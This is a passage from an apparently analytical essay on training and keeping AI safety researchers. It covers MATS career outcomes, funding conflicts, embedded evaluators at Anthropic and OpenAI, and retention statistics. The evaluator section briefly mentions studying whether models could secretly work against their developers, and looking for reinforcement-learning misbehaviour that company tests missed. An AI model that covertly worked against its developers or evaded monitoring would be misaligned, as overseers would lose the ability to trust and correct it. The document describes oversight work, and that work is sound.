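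Neel Nanda replied that he was obviously biased as a Google DeepMind employee, but that the preference seemed reasonable to him as long as it meant joining safety teams. He argued that whoever builds AGI needs an excellent safety team and that some research requires direct access to frontier models. He also thought the companies were better places to learn engineering. In that cohort, 44% of the research was on interpretability, where Anthropic and DeepMind had some of the main teams. Nanda was sceptical of inexperienced researchers founding organisations, because it is so hard to succeed.

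Akash agreed with much of this but pointed out that MATS chooses both the mentors and the fellows. He argued that if it mostly picks people who study how neural networks work internally, they will want to join companies that do the same research. He would have preferred MATS to be more like the ERA fellowship, where two thirds of the fellows were going to work on governance or technical governance.

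Ryan Kidd, replying for MATS, said the careers-fair survey showed little about how many fellows wanted to found organisations, because it had asked only which employers should attend. He thought MATS made company safety teams better and probably larger, since senior researchers could watch a candidate work for up to six and a half months before hiring them. To find more governance mentors, MATS had approached 25 researchers for the next two programmes, and seven had expressed interest. Only 3.7% of the alumni it had surveyed said they were working on making AI more capable. But Kidd shared the worry that well-meaning people might change their views inside a company, or find it hard to raise an alarm, and MATS was planning a workshop on the subject.

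Kidd also cited mentors' ratings of how strongly fellows cared about reducing risks from AI. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant that the fellow was partly motivated but might switch to other work if it became too inconvenient. Another commenter objected that many of the mentors worked at AI companies, so they had already made the choice that worried the commenter. Kidd answered that company mentors had given lower scores, on average rating 78% of their fellows 6 or higher, compared with 90% for other mentors.

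Kidd gave two possible explanations, that company mentors were stricter and that they had more fellows who cared less, and thought both were probably true. The critic thought the second was much more likely. We can't tell from the scores because each group of mentors rated different fellows. The scores also may not measure motivation well, since MATS mentors tend to give a fellow similar ratings on every quality.

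One critic claimed that by the end of a recent MATS cohort, half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. He thought MATS was responding to the employers with the most money, who want good machine learning engineers. Kidd rejected the claim about the fellows but agreed that more of the mentors now care mainly about how well someone carries out research, and he considered that a good thing. Someone who had attended two cohorts, two years apart, said that a few people in the later one had never really thought about the danger, though most were very concerned.

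The figures on where alumni go are reassuring up to a point. A later count by MATS found eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, which means work to make AI more powerful. If safety researchers each do an amount of good s, and capabilities researchers each do an amount of harm c, the alumni do more good than harm as long as

8s > c.

The organisers think this is easily true. Some critics doubt that s is positive for people inside the companies, because they think these researchers come under pressure to understate the risks. A higher ratio of safety jobs wouldn't reassure these critics, and better career data can't settle whether the companies' safety teams make the world safer.

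Some people extend the objection to the whole field, arguing that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If that counts against the field, the harm could outweigh any good it has done since. Others reply that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies must also credit them with creating the wider movement to prevent an AI catastrophe. Neither side can observe what would have happened without them, so a trainee shouldn't put much weight on this argument when choosing a programme.

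### Whether company money changes research

Many AI researchers have taken money from technology companies. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla published a study of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from a large technology company at some point. The study shows that conflicts of interest are common, but not that the professors would have reached different conclusions without the money. It covered only elite universities and left out professors whose funding wasn't public.

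In 2020, Joel Klinger and two colleagues compared the subjects of AI papers from companies and universities in a large archive of preprints. Research that involved companies covered a narrower range of topics. It concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing, and dealt less with ethics and social effects. This could be because companies steer research, or because they hire people who already like those methods.

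Medicine has much better evidence on how sponsors influence research. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Yet they did no worse on standard measures of quality, and were better at hiding from participants which treatment they were getting. The bias therefore probably came from elsewhere, such as choosing a comparison that made the new drug look good or not publishing some studies.

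If AI safety research works the same way as drug trials, checking each experiment carefully won't be enough, because a company could influence the results by choosing which questions its fellows study. But a drug trial usually tests a product the sponsor wants to sell, while safety fellows often look for faults. The Anthropic fellows who studied subliminal learning published a finding that was awkward for any company that trains models on other models' text. Their paper shows that company-funded research can lead to unwelcome published findings, though one paper can't show that the company would publish everything.

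A useful study would compare how often company-funded and independent researchers find a given fault when they run the same tests on the same models. Until someone does that study, it is reasonable for researchers to disclose company funding and for readers to scrutinise company-funded work more closely, without assuming it is wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but has a different employer, which could combine an insider's access with an outsider's freedom. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if the evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on real decisions.

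According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material.

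Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the terms. The table sets the agreements with Apollo Research and Goodfire beside two of the Anthropic arrangements that Reuters described:

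| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
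| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR will also examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, its evaluators can publish what they learn from talking to an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells them that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show it and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence outsiders most need from insiders.

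Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good choices but the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the terms unacceptable. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in late September. Apollo's team of six is due to spend four months at OpenAI, so its work will probably run into spring 2027.

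The clearest test so far comes from an earlier arrangement. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that this work began well before the September promise and was separate from it.

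METR was able to disagree with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. It also said that the public version of the risk report understated how much research was accelerating, which an outsider with only that version couldn't have known.

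Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions in general terms. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up, which is a fair concern for anyone worried about the pace of AI progress. The redactions also protect the company's commercial secrets.

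A British parliamentary committee then asked to see the omitted information. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to share it or the unredacted report. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Legislators therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which makes METR's independence more important.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, including for its own research and engineering. It would lose these benefits if the companies stopped cooperating. Accenture has closer ties to Anthropic, the company it evaluates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in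 an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but the managers of a joint business could still lose a lot if an evaluation went badly. A rule about dependence would work better if it covered the people and departments involved as well as the firm.

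Embedded evaluation could eventually become a good way to train researchers. A junior evaluator would see internal systems and learn from the people who build them, while being paid by another organisation. But a team of six with a few months to produce a report has little time to teach a beginner, so the first openings will probably go to people who already know how to evaluate models.

### Dependence on a few philanthropists

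Training outside the companies has a similar weakness, because much of the money comes from a few donors. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, funded much of MATS's early growth and supports many other safety organisations. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another large donor.

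If one major funder loses interest in a subject, several programmes may drop it at once. A fellow who wants to study it may then find no mentor with money for it, even though nobody has forbidden the research. One critic in the MATS discussion thought this was already happening, because funding had shifted towards the kind of research that AI companies do. Researchers may also hesitate to criticise a funder's views when they expect to apply for its next grant.

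Outside funding isn't always independent of the companies either. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. This is a conflict of interest but, like the professors' funding, it doesn't show that anyone has influenced a grant. A programme could reduce the concern by disclosing how much of its budget comes from people with stakes in AI companies.

A large donor can also disappear. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and the team that ran its charitable Future Fund resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. A charity that lost the source of 80% of its budget would have to close most of its programmes, while one with five equal funders would lose a fifth of its income if one of them collapsed.

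Funders can restrict careers as well as research. The Future of Life Institute requires Buterin fellows to give away half their pay if they join certain companies. This makes fellows less likely to join those companies, but it also leaves them less free to decide where they would do the most good. A company fellowship also steers people towards the company, though less explicitly.

Public money can reduce dependence on companies and philanthropists. A PhD student at York with a government stipend doesn't need either to approve of her thesis. But governments have priorities too. York also has few funded places for international students, so many people who could use that freedom can't get it.

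## Who stays, and where

A programme can train a hundred good researchers and still add little to the field if most of them leave it within a year or two. A retention figure is hard to interpret unless it distinguishes leaving the field from changing employers. A researcher who leaves OpenAI to do safety work at a charity, for example, is still in the field.

### How one career looks on three measures

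Suppose a physicist does a ten-week fellowship that a charity runs and funds. She then joins an AI company's safety team, and two years later she moves to another team there that works to improve the models' coding.

| Stage | With the same employer? | In safety work? | Independent of AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | No employer yet | Yes | Mostly |
| Company safety team | Yes | Yes | No |
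| Capabilities team, same company | Yes | No | No |

The company's staff figures would show that it kept her throughout. The fellowship would count her as a success if it surveyed her in her first two years at the company, but not in the third. Anyone who mainly wants more independent researchers would count her as lost when she took her first job.

A company can have high retention even as its safety researchers gradually move into product work. If a physicist it had trained in safety research left for METR instead, the company would lose her, but she would still be working on AI safety.

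Every OpenAI resident who received a permanent offer accepted it, and over 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined Anthropic. Neither company has published how long those people stayed, so these figures are very little help in determining who stays, and where.

### Where fellows go

The broadest public attempt to track where fellows go is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which was online by February 2026. Clay reviewed 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. He could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn.

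Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards, so 13 must have done both. Clay thought the 11.1% who did another afterwards looked inefficient, because he had picked programmes that should lead directly to a job. A reader replied that a fellowship is a way of paying for a career change, and that some people need six months for that instead of three.

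A fifth of ERA's fellows did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 6.9% of MATS's. ERA may therefore partly prepare fellows for other programmes. Clay found this surprising because ERA is about as competitive as most of the others.

Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He warns that this is a rough indication. He produced it quickly one summer, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in safety, and he said he had no formal definition of safety work. His dataset also includes people who were still doing their fellowships, and it isn't clear whether he removed them before calculating the 80%.

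People who leave the field may also be less likely to keep a safety fellowship on their profile. Suppose the profiles cover half of all alumni, and 80% of those people work in safety but only 50% of the others do. The true share would be 65%. (The coverage and the 50% are invented.)

Another reader asked how many alumni worked at frontier AI companies, and in which jobs. Clay estimated about 30 people, or 4.5%, but this left out anyone on a company's safety team and didn't separate people who make models more capable from others, such as policy staff. The dataset therefore doesn't show how many alumni work at these companies, or how many do capabilities work.

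*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, by Żurek, cites a similar figure from MATS, which says that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Żurek thinks the share for all such fellowships is unlikely to be much higher, and may well be lower for short or remote programmes. She adds that a fellowship which accepts less committed people will probably lose more of them, but has more chance of changing the careers of the rest.

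We can't tell whether people are leaving from MATS's newer figure, 75% of alumni who finished before 2026, because it adds the 2025 fellows, some of whom may still have been studying or looking for work.

Growth can also hide departures. Suppose 20 people finished a programme three years ago and 10 of them still work in safety, while 100 people finished last year and 90 still do. The programme can truthfully report that 83% of its alumni work in safety, although half of the older group has left the field. MATS has grown quickly, so its overall figure could have this problem. Separate figures for each cohort would show whether it does.

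"Working in safety" can also include people without a steady job. The 78% figure in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) includes both people with safety jobs or internships and people doing alignment research on their own. These independent researchers made up 29% of respondents. They didn't depend on AI companies, but many probably needed another grant to continue.

MATS's follow-up of its 2024 extension cohort is now mainly of historical interest. About five months after the extension ended, 61% of the 18 people MATS reached were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. One person had taken a technical job outside safety at a frontier AI company. People had had time to find a first job by then, but it was too early to tell whether they would stay in it.

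### Staff turnover at AI companies

No frontier AI company appears to publish how long its safety researchers stay. Outside firms estimate turnover, mostly from public career profiles, but for much larger groups of staff.

The best-known estimate comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), whose report on technology workers put Anthropic's retention at 80%. This is the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. OODA Loop gives SignalFire's estimates of how fast each company was hiring engineers compared with how fast it was losing them.

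The last column of the table shows a second set of figures, from Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). The figures are for 2025, except Google DeepMind's, which are from the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Still there after two years (investor's estimate) | Engineers hired per departure (investor's estimate) | Research staff hired per departure (Zeki) |
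|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.7 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.2 (all of Google) | 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.1 | 3 |

The two sets of hiring ratios differ widely, especially for Anthropic. The firms counted different jobs, and probably different periods, so neither set reliably measures how loyal a company's researchers are.

A hiring ratio also depends on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two companies each lose 10 of their 100 researchers in a year. If one hires 20 people and the other hires 100, their ratios are 2 and 10, even though researchers left both at the same rate. By Zeki's count, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at Google DeepMind, so growth must explain part of the gap between the two companies' ratios.

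Zeki also found that, of those who left Google DeepMind over the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, about 60% in total. Zeki didn't report on safety researchers separately, but if they behave like their colleagues, most of those who leave one AI company go to work for another.

### Closed teams and public departures

OpenAI has closed or broken up several safety teams, and press reports are the main evidence of what happened to their members. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. According to Fortune (2024), William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had already left that year, and OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information.

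Nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024, according to Kokotajlo in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). This is an estimate by a former employee who left after losing confidence in the company. It is still a large loss for OpenAI, but the field lost far fewer people. Leike went to lead safety research at Anthropic, and Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop.

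Sutskever is harder to classify. He founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that says its only product will be a safe AI system much more capable than people. It was one of about 29 new AI research companies that together raised $23 billion over two years (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). Someone who moves to a company like this may be doing safety research, capabilities research or both, and the company's name doesn't show which.

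When OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left to work on AI policy outside the industry. He said the rest of the staff would be "distributed among other teams", according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI also disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026 and transferred all seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. All seven remained employees at the time, but whether any of them still worked on safety depends on their new assignments.

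In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under the same vice president as research, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after five years at the company (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk.

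Nobody appears to have lost a job in that change. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic only in February, moved to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves. The Next Web also gives the best argument for the new arrangement, which is that people who assess risks may have more influence if they sit beside the engineers who build the models. Outsiders can't tell from an organisation chart whether the move has given them more influence.

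Some of the people who left later stayed in safety. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and announced that he would join METR to help make progress inside AI companies visible to the public (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, became chief scientist of Britain's AI safety institute, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. People also move between independent organisations. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, formerly chief scientist at Redwood Research, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

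It is too early to say whether others who left are lost to safety work, because that depends on what they do next. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and his announcement spread widely (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit around the start of October. It is also too early to say for the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn.

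People also move from outside organisations to the companies. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, then joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He is still in the field but counts as a loss on the independence measure.

These cases probably make the field look better at keeping people than it is. Reporters write about leaders and people who resign in protest, and these people often keep working on AI risk. Junior engineers who move from a safety team to a product team don't get press coverage.

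### Why people stay or leave

Pay attracts researchers to the companies and leads some to move between them. Current and former Google DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues were leaving partly for cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, and partly for pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has refused to match Meta's largest offers because he thinks it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. Anthropic still had the highest retention in the investor's estimate, so researchers don't always take the largest offer.

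Shares usually keep people with an employer for longer, because employees receive them over several years and lose the rest if they leave. But an engineer normally keeps her shares if she moves from safety to product work at the same company, so they do nothing to keep her in safety. They also make independent work expensive. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and receives another $300,000 a year in shares. If she takes a charity job at $150,000, she gives up $450,000 a year. (These figures are invented.)

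A public share offering can make it easier for employees to leave. Once they can sell their shares, some will have enough money to take a low-paid job or work without a salary. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, their safety teams could lose people to independent work, though others will stay to collect shares they haven't yet received.

Researchers also leave when the work changes. Zeki's researchers suggested that Google DeepMind's tighter publishing rules had made it less attractive to people who wanted to do open research. The company tightened those rules during a period when its hiring ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to 2 in 2026. It was also moving people towards products and facing richer competitors, so we can't say how much the rules contributed.

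Closing a team can push people out even if everyone gets another job in the company. A researcher who joined to study long-term risks may find that her new manager wants her to fix problems before the next launch. She then has to either give up her research subject or leave the company.

Disagreement about safety has driven many of the best-known exits. Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities for quite some time before they "reached a breaking point" (Nolan, 2025). Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported that Robinson thought OpenAI was moving too fast between launches to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

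The same worry can persuade people to stay. Benton writes that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because someone less careful may replace them if they leave, and they may take part in enormous harm if they stay. Two people can hold these beliefs with equal conviction and make opposite choices, so a resignation is poor evidence that the person who left cared more about safety than the colleagues who stayed.

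Staff who might leave can also influence a company while they still work there. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. But managers will take the threat of departures seriously only if people sometimes quit, so a safety team that nobody leaves isn't necessarily healthy. OpenAI's former exit agreements weakened this pressure by making it costly to leave and then criticise the company.

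### What an extra year is worth

The number of people working in a field depends on how many join and how long they stay. If both are steady,

researchers at work = entrants per year × average years each one stays.

If 100 people enter safety research each year and stay for four years, the field has 400 researchers, or 500 if they stay for five. Reaching 500 with four-year stays would take 125 entrants a year, so a fifth year adds as many researchers as a 25% increase in entrants.

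An extra year does even more for the supply of supervisors. Suppose people can supervise others once they have three years' experience:

| | Researchers | Of whom able to supervise |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 entrants a year, staying 4 years | 400 | 100 |
| 125 entrants a year, staying 4 years | 500 | 125 |
| 100 entrants a year, staying 5 years | 500 | 200 |

Longer stays and extra entrants each add 100 researchers, but longer stays double the number of supervisors, while extra entrants raise it by a quarter. Many organisations can't take on juniors because they lack supervisors, so keeping experienced people could matter more than running another fellowship.

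Keeping researchers may not be cheaper than training new ones, though. If three quarters of MATS fellows entered the field and none would have entered otherwise, 25 more entrants would take about 33 fellows and, at $30,000 each, cost $1 million a year. The same money would give each of the 100 people finishing their fourth year a $10,000 bonus, far less than an AI company can offer. The actual cost of new entrants would be higher, because this estimate leaves out mentors' time and the fellows who would have entered anyway.

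The answer also depends on whether we care about staffing at entrants' first employers or across the field. If the same 100 entrants a year stay with their first employers for two years and in safety work for five, those employers have 200 of them at any one time and the field has 500. An employer that raised its own retention by discouraging moves to other safety organisations would gain staff without adding anyone to the field.

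We can't fill in the formula with real numbers, because nobody has measured how long safety researchers stay. The investor's estimates show how much it could vary. If employees left at a constant rate, a company that kept a share R of them after two years would have an average stay of

−2 / ln R years.

That gives about nine years for Anthropic's 80% retention rate and five for OpenAI's 67%. The nine years is an extrapolation, since Anthropic has existed only since 2021. Both rates cover all kinds of staff and measure time with one employer, whereas the formula requires time in the field.

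The steady state also takes time to reach. No one in a new field can complete a fifth year until the field is five years old, so longer stays matter less to someone who expects AI systems to take over much of the work before then.

### The missing records

Measuring retention properly would require following the same people for several years, including those who stop answering surveys. Researchers would need to record when each person finished training and, for every later job, whether the work was about safety, who paid for it and why the person left.

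MATS has surveyed its alumni more than once and could publish results for the same cohort one, two and three years after it finished. Clay lists this as an open question and offers to share his data with people who want to work on it. For the PhD route, CHAI's list shows where former students work now, but not when they took those jobs or what they did in between.

Companies could close the largest gap in the data by reporting a few numbers each year. Suppose a company starts the year with 100 safety researchers. Eight leave the company, five of them for safety jobs elsewhere, and another 12 move to its product teams. The company still employs 92 of the original 100, but 85 are still in safety work, including the five who went elsewhere. Companies already know how many researchers they keep and how many transfer, and they could learn most of the rest by asking people who resign where they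 are going.
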